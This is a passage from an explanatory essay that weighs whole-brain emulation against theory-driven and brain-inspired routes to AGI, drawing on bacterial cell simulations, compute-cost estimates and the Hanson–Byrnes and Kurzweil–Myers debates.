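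The model has 1,900 parameters from more than 900 publications. *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that 128 simulated cells agreed with experiments on doubling time, chemical composition and gene expression. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports that simulating one division took about 10 hours, roughly as long as the real bacterium takes to divide. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*, which describes a competition to estimate the parameters of a modified version of the model, gives a time of about one day on a single processor core. Each simulated minute therefore took between one and two and a half minutes of computing.

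Later work has concentrated on JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California stripped down to 493 genes. Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, modelled where its molecules are as well as how many there are. Methods of this kind divide the cell into small boxes with sides of length *ℓ* and volume *v*. Two kinds of molecule, A and B, can react only when they are in the same box. In a short time *dt*,

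chance that an A and a B react = k n_A n_B dt / v

chance that a molecule hops to a given neighbouring box = D dt / ℓ²

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of each molecule in the box, *k* is the speed of the reaction and *D* is how fast the molecule diffuses. The computer draws random numbers to decide what happens, so no two simulated cells have the same history. Thornburg's team treated gene activity in this way and used ordinary rate equations for metabolism, where the molecules are far more numerous.

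The researchers took the cell's outline and the positions of its 503 ribosomes, which build proteins, from electron microscope images of frozen cells. They also had counts of its proteins. Most of the reaction speeds came from related organisms, and they scaled the starting concentrations of small molecules mainly from *E. coli*, a much larger bacterium. When the measured count of one sugar-processing enzyme looked too low, they raised it from 227 to 775 to match the concentration in *E. coli*. About a fifth of the genes that code for proteins had no clear function.

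Simulating 20 minutes of a cell's life took 8 to 10 hours on one GPU. The team simulated eight cells for that long, which was too short for any to grow much or copy its DNA. For the full life cycle, they used a version that needs less computation because it treats the cell's contents as evenly mixed. In that version, 33 of 207 cells ran out of a molecule they needed to take in sugar. The other cells doubled their surface area in 97 minutes on average, compared with a measured doubling time of 105 minutes.

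### A complete cell cycle

In March 2026, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues simulated the same bacterium in three dimensions from birth to division (*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, 2026). Yates (2026) reports in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. According to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), 50 such runs took 15,000 GPU-hours, which is 300 for each cell, or nearly three for each simulated minute. Each run took four to six days on two GPUs, one of which was used only to compute the chromosome's motion.

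Some of this accuracy was built in. The team set the speed of DNA copying at about 100 letters a second, based on measurements in related bacteria. Two copying machines travel in opposite directions around a circular chromosome of 543,379 letters, so they need

543,379 / (2 × 100) ≈ 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes

Copying begins after about 5 minutes and, as expected, finishes at about 50 in the simulated cell. The doubling of the membrane, which sets the length of the whole cycle, is a better test because it depends on how quickly the cell makes lipids and proteins. However, the team also used images of real cells to constrain growth.

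The model also needed help to divide. Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, disclose that a small "fictitious force" had pulled the two copies of the chromosome apart. In the new study they replaced it with a real mechanism, in which ring-shaped protein complexes called SMC push the DNA out into loops. They found that the result depended mostly on one number:

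loop coverage = N v τ / L

Here *N* is the number of complexes on each chromosome, *v* is how fast they move, *τ* is how long they stay on the DNA and *L* is the chromosome's length. The chromosomes generally separated when this number was above 1. But in these runs the team replaced metabolism with simple growth curves. They also had to swell the simulated DNA to three times its normal width every two seconds of cell time, because it otherwise clumped in a way that DNA in real cells does not. They suspect the model may lack some physics, perhaps the electrical repulsion between strands.

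Even the measurements used to check the model are unsettled. In 2022 Thornburg and colleagues reported that growing cells contain more than three copies of the point where DNA copying starts for every copy of the point where it ends. The 2022 model could not produce a ratio above 2. The 2026 model gives 1.28, which is close to a new measurement of about 1.2 but would be badly wrong by the earlier figure. The two experiments used different methods and may have sampled different stages of growth.

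None of these models follows individual atoms. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a finer model of JCVI-syn3A that represents the shapes of the cell's molecules. Its builders made the model cell half as wide as the real one, with an eighth of the volume, to keep the computation manageable.

### Virtual cells learned from data

Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and nobody can yet write down all the reactions inside a cell. Several groups are instead training neural networks, often called *virtual cells*, on measurements of gene activity. Experimenters switch off a gene or add a drug, then count the RNA copies of thousands of genes in each cell. The network learns to predict how the counts will change. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a model called State, trained on data from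 about 170 million untreated cells and more than 100 million treated ones.

Counting a cell's RNA kills the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after a treatment. Modellers instead compare treated and untreated populations, and assume that RNA counts capture most of what matters about a cell's condition. They also rely heavily on cells grown in dishes, without the neighbours they would have in an embryo. A prediction takes very little computing, but the amount can't be given per simulated minute, because such a model typically predicts the treated state directly from the untreated one without simulating the time between.

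Also in 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven earlier deep learning models on cells in which experimenters had altered two genes at once. None did better than simply adding the separate effects:

change from A and B = change from A + change from B

This sum leaves out interactions between genes, which an embryo needs to turn one cell into hundreds of types. Newer networks may well predict more accurately than the sum. But to simulate an embryo's growth, a modeller would have to feed a network's predictions back into it thousands of times, for combinations of genes and neighbouring cells that nobody has measured, and the errors would accumulate.

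### Tissues that grow

Researchers who simulate growing tissue simplify the cells drastically. In a common approach, each cell is a soft ball that sticks to its neighbours and resists being squeezed. Cells are so small that friction stops them almost at once, so the velocity of cell *i* depends only on the forces acting on it at that moment:

vᵢ = (1/η) Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ

Here Fᵢⱼ is the push or pull from cell *j* and η is the friction. Other rules determine when a cell divides, dies or changes type. PhysiCell, a program published in 2018, can simulate 100,000 to a million such cells on a desktop computer. In 2025, BioDynaMo's developers reported that their similar program had run about half a trillion simple agents, several times the number of cells in a human brain.

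The simulation closest to a growing brain dates from 2013, when Frederic Zubler and colleagues in Zurich started with one precursor cell and gave it an artificial genome, a short set of instructions that all its descendants inherited. The descendants divided, moved into layers like those of the cortex, and grew dendrites and axons that branched like those of neurons in a cat's visual cortex. Each cell followed the shared instructions according to its own state and the chemical signals around it, without a plan of the whole.

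The researchers wrote those instructions themselves, knowing what cortex looks like. They showed that a small set of local rules can build a layered tissue, but development in real organisms may follow quite different rules. Simulating development from an actual genome would mean replacing each rule with the chemistry behind it, and the bacterial models give some idea of how difficult that would be.

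### What a simulated worm might cost

*C. elegans* would be a sensible first animal to simulate. Its body has about a thousand cells, and it grows from egg to adult in about three days. Biologists have recorded every cell division along the way, so they could check a simulated embryo cell by cell. A successful simulation would also produce the synapse strengths that modellers of the adult worm's nervous system lack.

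Nobody has published an estimate of the computing time this would take, so the figures below extrapolate from simulations of bacteria. Three days is 4,320 minutes. The second and third rows use the 2026 figure of about three GPU-hours per simulated minute.

| Assumption | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A worm cell costs as much as the 2012 *M. genitalium* | 1,000 cells × 72 hours × 2.4 core-hours | 170,000 core-hours |
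| A worm cell costs as much as the 2026 JCVI-syn3A | 1,000 cells × 4,320 minutes × 3 GPU-hours | 13 million GPU-hours |
| Cost rises with volume, at the 2026 rate | 10 million bacterial volumes × 4,320 minutes × 3 GPU-hours | 130 billion GPU-hours |

The first two rows treat a worm cell as if it were a bacterium, which greatly underestimates the computation needed. The third row adjusts for size, because a larger cell has more molecules to track. It treats the adult worm as a cylinder 1 millimetre long and 0.06 millimetres wide, and assumes that the worm grows exponentially after hatching. This gives the worm an average volume of about 500,000 cubic micrometres, compared with about 0.05 for the bacterium.

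A university cluster could complete the first total in about a week. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the second would cost $26 million and the third $260 billion. The third would take 100,000 GPUs nearly 150 years.

Even 130 billion may be too low. A worm has about 20,000 genes, forty times as many as the bacterium, and its cells switch them on and off in far more complicated ways. Simulating the bacterium's chromosome already took up one of the two GPUs, and each worm cell has about 370 times as much DNA. But a modeller might not need to follow every molecule. The estimate in the first row is so much lower mainly because the 2012 model tracks quantities and leaves out most positions. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly a million, and the gap is even larger because a GPU is much faster than a processor core. They mostly show how much the computation required depends on the level of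 detail.

Adding machines does not necessarily make such a run finish sooner. The 2026 simulation of a bacterium ran 55 to 82 times slower than the real cell. If every worm cell had its own pair of GPUs and ran at that pace, simulating the worm's three days of growth would still take five to eight months. Even with unlimited computing power, the run would not yet produce a worm, because biologists have not measured most of the reaction speeds it would need.

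### The genome-size argument

Supporters of this approach can point out how small the starting data are. In August 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was reported as arguing that the design of the brain is in the genome, which limits how complicated that design can be. His arithmetic was:

3 billion letters × 2 bits = 6 billion bits ≈ 800 million bytes

after removing repetition ≈ 50 million bytes

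half of that for the brain ≈ 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code

The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". He wrote, "The genome is not the program; it's the data." In his view, the genome holds molecular tools and some conditional logic, and the brain emerges as billions of cells use these tools to respond to each other and their surroundings. Deriving a brain from the genome would therefore require simulating all of development.

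One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's method would shrink to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps control cell growth, but its effect depends on several other proteins, and biologists had to discover this by experiment.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He had offered the genome as one of several arguments against the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He also said his forecast was two decades, and only for understanding the brain's basic principles of operation. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that both men agreed that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. They still disagreed about whether the genome's size is evidence of the brain's complexity.

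In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that the amount of information in a seed does not limit the complexity of the process it starts. Counting the transistors in a processor, for example, does not measure the information in the programs people run on it.

A rough inequality helps to separate the claims:

shortest description of a grown brain ≤ genome + rest of the egg + laws of chemistry + surroundings and upbringing + chance events

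Kurzweil is right that the design a human inherits has to come from the first two terms, but the wiring contains far more information. Specifying the target of each of 100 trillion synapses among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits per synapse, or some 450 terabytes, nearly 20 million times his 25 million bytes. Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, another version of Kurzweil's case, accepts a gap of this kind and explains it by processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves. Someone who only wants to build a typical brain does not need to copy one person's chance events, because a random number generator can supply others.

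Myers's processor analogy works well for the fourth term, because a person's knowledge comes from outside the genome, as software comes from outside the processor. It works less well for a newborn's brain, because the womb supplies food and some signals but hardly a plan of the cortex. Myers also objected to treating the cortex as copies of one module, because each pyramidal neuron has its own shape and connections, and these differences matter. Kurzweil can accept this if the differences come from chance and experience, but a simulation would still have to generate suitable differences.

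Myers's best point is about the laws of chemistry. Nobody can calculate a whole cell from them, even if they are short to write down, so modellers have to use thousands of measured facts about particular molecules instead. The bacterial models suggest how much code this adds. The *M. genitalium* genome has about 580,000 letters, or 145,000 bytes. At Kurzweil's rate of 25 bytes a line, it should need fewer than 6,000 lines of code, even without compression. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* puts the 2012 program at nearly 3,000 pages, which is about 150,000 lines at 50 lines a page.

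That is about 26 times Kurzweil's rate, even though the model left out most of the cell's spatial layout. At the same ratio, his estimate of a million lines for a brain would become 26 million, still far fewer than the trillions he was arguing against. One bacterium is a poor basis for the ratio, but the result suggests he could be badly wrong about the number and still right that the design is not astronomically large.

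Myers also correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein sequence and get back a complete description of its functions. But he had called predicting how proteins fold an essential first step, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins. Biologists may therefore be able to calculate some of the missing facts that he expected them to have to measure.

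A short description can also take an enormous amount of computing to carry out. At the pace of the 2026 bacterium simulation, a simulated child would take centuries to grow up. A modeller could avoid most of this computing by simulating development only until the brain's wiring has formed, then replacing each cell with a much simpler model neuron. The simulated embryo would then serve as a brain scan, with the advantage of a record of every molecule. The modeller would still have to decide which molecules to leave out of the simpler neurons.

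## Is a brain easier to model than its cells?

Anyone who replaces a simulated cell with a simpler model neuron assumes that most of the cell's chemistry has nothing to do with thinking. The economist Robin Hanson considers this reasonable and uses it to argue that simulating a brain should be easier than inventing a substitute for one. Steven Byrnes argues the reverse. He thinks cells are full of details a modeller cannot safely leave out, and that the principles of human intelligence are much simpler than the adult brain that results from them.

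### Hanson's bet on cells

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson compares brain emulation with "ordinary AI", his name for all the other usual ways of writing intelligent software. His argument has five premises:

1. On either path, people have to understand something well enough to make a working substitute for it.
2. For ordinary AI, they have to understand the whole brain, at least well enough to find algorithms that do nearly everything useful that it does.
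3. For emulation, they only have to understand brain cells. A model cell must take in signals, change its internal state and send out signals, but it can leave out the machinery that a real cell uses to reproduce or defend itself.
4. Emulation also needs brain scans and a lot of computing power, but simple cells would reduce both needs, because the scans could be coarser and the computers smaller.
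5. A good model of a brain cell is probably simpler than a good substitute for a brain.

Hanson calls the fifth premise a bet. In the parts of the brain that researchers have emulated, such as the first stages of sight and hearing, the cells seem to do something fairly simple. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Hanson also argues that evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the physical variables that carry signals should be well insulated from everything else in the cell. Elsewhere he points out that a blow to the head or a moderate dose of a drug disturbs a huge number of molecules, yet people can still do most of what their jobs require.

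Hanson also cites artificial ears, which let deaf people hear without reproducing the ear's physics. But engineers designed the cochlear implant by working out what the inner ear does, which is to split sound into frequency bands and pass them to the nerve. They then built a device that does roughly the same without modeling the ear's cells. Dialysis machines likewise do much of a kidney's work, although nobody can fully simulate a kidney. In both cases, replacing the organ's function was easier than modeling the organ cell by cell, so these examples support the theory route at least as well as they support his argument. They don't prove much about brains, because neither organ does anything nearly as varied.

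That variety is Hanson's main reason for thinking a whole brain is hard to replace. A simple system may be able to do any one human task, but doing them all might take a complex system. He doubts that intelligence has a simple essence.

Hanson also says he would be wrong only if people found a design for intelligence far simpler than evolution's, and if evolution's design depended on complicated cells that even a clever modeller could not simplify. He thinks this combination is unlikely because evolution would have had to miss every simplification that preserved intelligence, despite strong selection for brains that need fewer resources.

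### What carries over to the theory route

"Ordinary AI" covers much more than the theory route. It includes large language models, whose designers never worked out what each part of the brain computes. Because of these models, Hanson's point that successful AI systems have done only a small range of human tasks is out of date, but they are not evidence that anyone is close to a theory of the brain. If they became AGI, Hanson would lose his bet without the theory route having succeeded.

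His second premise does carry over. Someone who builds from a theory also has to replace nearly everything useful a brain does, and the machine will lack any function the theory leaves out. Yamakawa emphasises one advantage the theorist has over other AI developers, which is that the brain's layout rules out many possible designs.

However, a theorist has to explain an existing system, while other developers only have to make something that works. Writing on Edge, the roboticist Hans Moravec cites the rule of "downhill synthesis and uphill analysis" from Valentino Braitenberg, who studied small nervous systems. It means that building a circuit that behaves in a certain way is usually easier than explaining how an existing circuit does it. The rule seems to favour simulation over theory, since a modeller can copy a circuit without explaining it. But Moravec didn't expect simulation to be the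 winning route either. He thought that people who barely understood their simulation would have few ways to improve it, that fine detail would take a lot of computing power, and that ethical objections would grow as the simulation approached human scale. He also said that nobody knows how hard it would be to reach human-level intelligence this way.

### Byrnes's bet on the learning algorithm

Byrnes would reject the second premise as Hanson states it. The machine can learn most of what an adult brain does, so its builder doesn't have to replace all of it. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* loosely compares building a brain-like AGI to training an image-recognition network, which an engineer can do without knowing what any particular connection in the finished network will do. On this view, neuroscientists who try to explain every circuit in an adult brain have taken on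 a far harder job than AGI requires.

He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, "learns from scratch". He means that the signals from these parts are useless to the animal at first and become useful only as it learns during its life. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains innate circuits that produce instincts and guide the learning.

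Part of Byrnes's evidence is that newborns seem to make very little use of the cortex. Another part is that some circuits appear to mix their inputs at random on a small scale, and the cells that receive such a mixture cannot use it until they have learned what it means. However, neurons in the visual cortex of animals that have never opened their eyes already respond best to lines at particular angles. Byrnes can partly answer this, because waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open and could give the cortex something to learn from. Blocking these waves disrupts the visual cortex considerably.

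Even if Byrnes is right about all this, the learning algorithm could still be complex. He says that 50,000 very different algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still count as learning from scratch. To conclude that the theory route is easier, he also has to assume that the cortex runs variations on one algorithm. The Thousand Brains theory depends on the same assumption, for which the evidence is mixed.

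The innate part could be complicated too. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a researcher who admires Byrnes's division recalls proposing in 2016 that evolution has built many specialised cost functions into the brain. A cost function measures the error that a learning system tries to reduce, and different ones might train different parts of the cortex. If so, a short learning algorithm might produce human intelligence only when combined with a long list of goals that nobody has written down. Byrnes is less confident that people can understand the brainstem and hypothalamus than that they can understand the cortex. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499, and there may be no simple explanation of what it computes. He thinks AGI could work without some of this innate machinery, including much of what underlies human social instincts.

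### Why Byrnes doubts that cells are simple

Byrnes's eight examples directly challenge Hanson's fifth premise. In one, certain neurons in a mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes while her young are suckling, releasing a pulse of the hormone oxytocin that makes her milk flow. This behaviour takes one sentence to describe, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the cells, even though the neurons were unusually easy to reach and everyone knew what the model was supposed to do. In the computer model that solved the problem, published in 2008, the cells release oxytocin and another chemical from their dendrites, which textbooks treat as the input side of a neuron.

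A neuron's behavior can also depend on input from hours earlier. If an animal eats something new and feels sick a few hours later, it learns to avoid that food. The mechanism seems to involve two molecular changes in neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste, and one wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron depends only on the last few seconds of input could not make sense of the data. Byrnes adds that many receptors set off chains of reactions inside the cell instead of just letting ions through. These reactions can change almost anything about the neuron, including how its synapses learn, and can take almost any length of time.

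He also questions how many kinds of component there are. The dispute can be put in a rough form:

work for simulation ≈ N × work to characterise one kind of component

work for theory ≈ M × work to find out what one circuit does and how to program it

Here *N* is the number of different kinds of neuron, synapse and other cellular parts, and *M* is the number of different functional circuits. Hanson's argument is most attractive if *N* is much smaller than *M*, as when a few standard parts make up many different circuits. Byrnes suspects that the two numbers are about equal. He puts *M* at no more than hundreds or low thousands, because about 20,000 protein-coding genes must specify the brain's design and the rest of the body.

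That limit is not very firm, because genes work in combination, and if it applies to circuits it should also apply to cell types. The Allen Institute says the number of neuron types is unknown but probably in the hundreds. The counts therefore don't settle much, and the comparison depends on how hard each item is to model. The milk example supports Byrnes here, because a programmer who needs a pulse every few minutes can write one in a line or two of code.

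It is unclear how much these cellular details matter for AGI. An AGI doesn't need to release milk, and Byrnes accepts that few people would mind if an emulation lacked taste aversion. But he suspects that similar slow chemistry affects ordinary thought. For instance, people seem to find it easier to use an idea they had three hours ago than one they last thought about yesterday. He vaguely remembers a paper that proposed a molecular mechanism for this but couldn't find it, so the link between these details and intelligence is still mostly a suspicion.

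Byrnes sometimes holds the two routes to different standards. He has written that human intelligence should be easier to understand than the entire nervous system of a tiny worm. By human intelligence he means a known set of abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing a machine, while a complete account of the worm would have to cover every behaviour that helps it survive, including some that matter only once in several generations. He doesn't claim that a human nervous system is simpler than a worm's. But someone who simulates a brain to get AGI can also aim for only the known abilities, and would then need a much less faithful model than someone trying to preserve a particular person.

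### Birds and aeroplanes

Hanson thinks people are unlikely to find a much simpler design than evolution did, but *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) gives reasons to expect that they will. A brain ten times larger would use about ten times as much energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so selection would favour specialised circuits over more neurons. A longer childhood would give an animal more time to learn but also more time to be eaten, so selection favoured instincts. An engineer with a data centre faces neither problem. Kokotajlo concludes that the human brain would look just as complicated even if a simple network ten times its size could do the same work, so its complexity is almost no evidence that AGI will be hard to build.

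Kokotajlo uses flight as an example. In the late 1800s, a sceptic could have pointed out that nobody knew how birds soared without flapping or steered without crashing. Aeroplanes turned out not to need most of what birds do, and there is still no complete theory of flapping flight. Kokotajlo guessed that the deciding factor had been engines' power-to-weight ratio. An assistant then collected figures for historical engines. The ratio had improved steadily, and the Wright brothers flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle. For AI, he thinks the corresponding factors are network size and training time.

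Kokotajlo calls the case weak evidence and would like to see a study of other inventions that had a model in nature. The comparison is also flawed because flight is a single ability with an obvious test, while general intelligence covers the wide range of tasks that Hanson worries about. Early aeronauts also knew what they needed from a wing. According to *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms*, the Wrights studied birds, helped develop simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. They could check their theory of the part that mattered on a small piece of the machine. Nobody has identified an equivalent of lift in the brain, and general intelligence may have no small part that can be tested on its own.

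If the analogy does hold, it supports AI in general more than the theory route. Aeroplanes took the wing from birds but left out the feathers and flapping, and the first artificial general intelligence could similarly be a very large trained network that borrows little from biology. The analogy supports simulation even less, because the builders have no equivalent of the principle of lift for working out which features of a neuron they can leave out.

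Kokotajlo's test for objections still holds. Someone who says that AGI is far off because brains have some special property must show that AGI needs the property and that engineers will not soon find a way to reproduce it. Byrnes's examples of strange cells do not meet this test, but he does not offer them as objections to AGI. They are objections to emulation, because people building an emulation can less easily find another way to do what a cell does if they have not identified what that is.

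### Checking a model of the hippocampus

Suppose a team has scanned a human hippocampus, which helps form memories, and built a simulation from the scan. The simulated cells fire and nothing obviously goes wrong. The team now has to decide whether the model is right.

Randal Koene, a computational neuroscientist who co-founded the Carboncopies Foundation and reportedly coined the term "whole brain emulation", said in a podcast interview that this problem had changed his mind. He used to emphasise that a team only had to know how the underlying mechanisms worked to emulate a brain. He now finds that "a bit naïve", because it assumes that the team collected the right data, converted them correctly into the model's parameters and chose a suitable kind of model. Testing those assumptions requires a fairly good understanding of how a human hippocampus works, which the team needs before it can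 check whether the model matches the hippocampus of the person it scanned. Koene still thinks a team can emulate a person without understanding everything about them, because the scan supplies what is particular to that person.

Byrnes drew attention to the interview and agreed with its conclusion, but mainly for a different reason. He expects emulation to be so much harder than brain-inspired AGI that people will understand the brain's algorithms first. He accepts that a computer can run a program nobody understands, but this works because engineers know exactly what the processor does with each instruction, as they did for the chip in Jonas and Kording's experiment. Neuroscientists have no such specification and usually discover what a model lacks when it fails to do something they expected. Byrnes argues that until a simulation reproduces the right high-level behaviour, its builders have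 "a bad model and no clue how to fix it". Even a close match can mislead them, because an error of a few per cent might be harmless in one circuit but ruinous in another.

Koene's argument needs qualifying, because a team checking a model has to know what a hippocampus does but not necessarily how it does it. Recordings of a real hippocampus and its inputs would be enough for many tests, even if nobody could explain the recordings. Shiu and colleagues checked their fly model this way, by comparing it with known responses to sugar, without a theory of the whole feeding circuit.

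Most of the human brain has no such convenient output. The hippocampus sends its signals to other regions, whose correct responses are just as uncertain, and researchers can't record from all its neurons in a living person. The team could instead simulate the whole brain and then test whether the simulation could hold a conversation. That test could show that the simulation worked even if nobody understood the hippocampus. But if the simulation produced only noise, the team would have little idea which of its 86 billion model neurons to correct.

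So the simulation route needs more theory than a set of cell models provides. It needs at least a description of what each major brain region should do under various conditions, and finding that description is part of the goal of the theory route.

### The attempts compared

None of the attempts so far directly tested whether brains or cells are easier to model, but most provide relevant evidence.

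| Attempt | What the builders had to understand | How far it got | Bearing on the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spaun** | The functions of several brain regions | Eight tasks, fixed in advance | Partial theories can work |
| **Whole brain architecture** | The function of every circuit | Wiring for the whole brain, functions for a few regions | Finding functions is slow |
| **Thousand Brains (Monty)** | One learning algorithm for the cortex | Learns and recognises objects | Favours Byrnes, for one ability |
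| **Digital twin of mouse visual cortex** | Very little about cells or circuits | Predicts responses to new images | Prediction may need neither |
| **Worm models** | The response of each neuron | Crawling and moving towards food | Against simple cell models |
| **Shiu's fly** | One rule for every neuron | Predicts feeding and grooming responses | Favours Hanson |
| **Lappalainen's fly** | Wiring, and the task of the circuit | Predicts responses to movement | Simple cells, with help from theory |
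| **Blue Brain** | Ion channels and cell shapes in detail | Realistic activity, no behaviour | Unclear, since the wiring was inferred |
| **Human-scale runs** | Simple neurons and average wiring | Activity, but no general abilities | Shows only that computers can cope |
| **Simulated bacteria** | Thousands of facts about one cell | A complete cell cycle | Whole cells are hard, but Hanson needs only their signalling |

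The best support for Hanson's claim about simple cells is Shiu's fly model. The worm is evidence against it, although the worm researchers set a harder test. Byrnes counts the worm among his eight examples, but in the later discussion he conceded that it is not a "slam dunk" against human emulation, because a well-informed person who had worked on the worm was more hopeful.

Neither animal model tests the hardest part of the premise, which is learning. Hanson's model cells have to change their internal states as real ones do, which includes changing their synapses over a lifetime of learning. The synapses in Shiu's fly model never change, so although it is good evidence that simple models can capture what some neurons do from moment to moment, it provides no evidence about how neurons learn. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the possibility that a partial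 emulation, with the brain's electrical structure but no learning, would be useful and fairly easy to make. Such an emulation would not be AGI, because it couldn't learn.

The fourth premise, that scanning and computing needs shrink if cells are simple, is only partly true. It holds for computing, where estimates for a human brain differ by a factor of about 300 million depending on the level of detail, and for the chemical side of scanning. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* argues that a plan to mark many kinds of receptor with coded fluorescent labels would most likely fail because nobody could label enough of the proteins in the cell membrane. If simple model neurons were good enough, most of those labels would be unnecessary.

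But simple cells would not make the wiring any easier to trace, because a point neuron needs the same connections as a detailed one. At recent prices, mapping a human connectome would cost trillions of dollars even if every neuron obeyed the two equations in Shiu's model. So unless mapping becomes much cheaper, Hanson could be right about cells and still wrong about which method is easier.

The evidence on whole brains is harder to interpret. Spaun and Monty show that people can turn a partial theory of the brain into a working machine, but neither has general intelligence. Hanson could explain this by arguing that each task is simple but the full set is not, while Byrnes could argue that nobody has yet built the complete learning algorithm, since Spaun's designers fixed most of its connections in advance and Monty learns only objects. A better test would be whether a brain-based system could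 keep acquiring different kinds of ability without its designers adding a component for each one.

Byrnes also has to show that people can find the algorithm, which may be hard even if it is short. There are 2ⁿ possible programs of *n* bits, or about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits. Theorists don't search blindly, and neuroscience rules out many candidates, but they may not recognise the right algorithm until they have most of it working. People who model cells can check their model of each cell type against recordings, so they can make progress one type at a time. This is an advantage for simulation, provided the recordings capture what matters.

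Both men also give understanding a large role, which machine learning makes questionable. The digital twin predicts neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, although its builders did not work out what the cells or circuits do. One reply to Byrnes's essay proposed extending this idea to a whole animal. Cameras and sensors would record everything a mouse did, and engineers would train a network to make a virtual mouse behave like the real one. A second network could then learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. Byrnes has objected to a similar proposal for people, arguing that brain recordings are scarce and expensive while ordinary AI can learn from an enormous amount of video. If he is right, AI that doesn't start from the brain has the advantage here too.

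### Which assumptions reverse the conclusion

Hanson and Byrnes disagree about how simple an adequate model of a brain cell can be, and about how simple the brain's learning system is, including its innate goals. Either could be simple or complex regardless of the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Simple learning system | Complex learning system |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple cell models are enough** | Either route could work; theory avoids the cost of a scan, but someone has to find the algorithm | Hanson's case: simulation is easier, if mapping becomes affordable |
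| **Cells need detailed models** | Byrnes's case: theory is easier | Both routes are very hard, and AGI is more likely to come from AI not based on the brain |

Hanson assumes that the signals in a cell are well insulated from the rest of its chemistry. If learning and thought instead depend on hundreds of molecules whose amounts differ from cell to cell, the scans have to capture those molecules and the model has to update them. That alone is enough to reverse his conclusion that simulation has the advantage, even if intelligence is as complicated as he believes. His case would also be weaker if the brain's learning system were simple, because the builders of ordinary AI would then only have to match what a brain starts with, and experience could supply the rest.

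Byrnes's critical assumption is that the cortex and the circuits that guide it contain few enough distinct parts for people to work out. If human intelligence instead depends on hundreds of learning rules and cost functions that are useful only together, a theorist would have to discover nearly all of them before the machine did anything impressive. A modeller with adequate cell models could copy them from a brain without knowing they existed, but would still face Koene's problem if the copy didn't work.

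## How the routes affect each other and what forecasters say

A team trying to copy a brain would produce maps, recordings and cell models for many years before it finished. People building AI on the brain's principles could use all of them, and could build general intelligence first even if the copying team had done most of the work. Hanson and Byrnes don't account for this, because they compare the routes as if the people on each would start from nothing and work alone.

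### Spillover into brain-inspired AI

In The Conversation in 2014, Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, wrote that he expected work on emulation to lead to *neuromorphic AI* before it produced even a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind. Neuromorphic AI is his term for AI that borrows elements from biology without being biologically realistic. He expected a faithful copy of a particular person to come later still. He thought emulation would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough, whereas a full understanding of the brain was "a very long way off". But programmers might be able to build neuromorphic AI without a full understanding. They already knew that the brain is a neural network, that it learns from reward, and that it handles perception in a hierarchy, and a few more principles like these might be enough.

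Neuromorphic AI would need much less than a theory of the whole brain, so spillover could beat both routes.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, traced the technologies that three kinds of AGI would depend on:

| | AI designed from scratch | Neuromorphic AI | Whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing hardware** | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary, and probably more of it |
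| **AI research** | Necessary | Helps neuroscientists | Helps neuroscientists |
| **Neuroscience** | Not needed | Necessary, mostly concepts | Necessary, mostly details |
| **Nanoscale neural probes** | Not needed | Useful | Probably necessary |

Neuromorphic AI and emulation have nearly the same requirements, but neuromorphic AI needs more conceptual understanding of the brain and emulation needs more detailed knowledge of it. AI software also helps engineers design chips, faster chips let programmers test more software, and both help neuroscientists analyse data. It is therefore hard to speed up one kind of AGI without speeding up the others.

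Eth thought nanoscale neural probes, which would work in large numbers and record from parts of a cell in a living brain, might be an exception. He considered emulation unlikely without them, because much of the brain's information processing happens inside synapses, so he argued that developing them would favour emulation over neuromorphic AI. He wanted that outcome because he agreed with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI was more dangerous than either emulation or AI designed from scratch. It would be messier than designed AI, and so harder to align with human values, and it would lack the compassion an emulation might inherit from a person.

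The argument for probes has two weaknesses. Eth himself says that probes would also help reveal the architecture and function of neural circuits, which is what builders of neuromorphic AI most need to know. And Zanichelli and colleagues propose making the live measurements in small animals and getting the rest from preserved tissue, so their plan might never require probes in a human brain.

### Using a piece without understanding it

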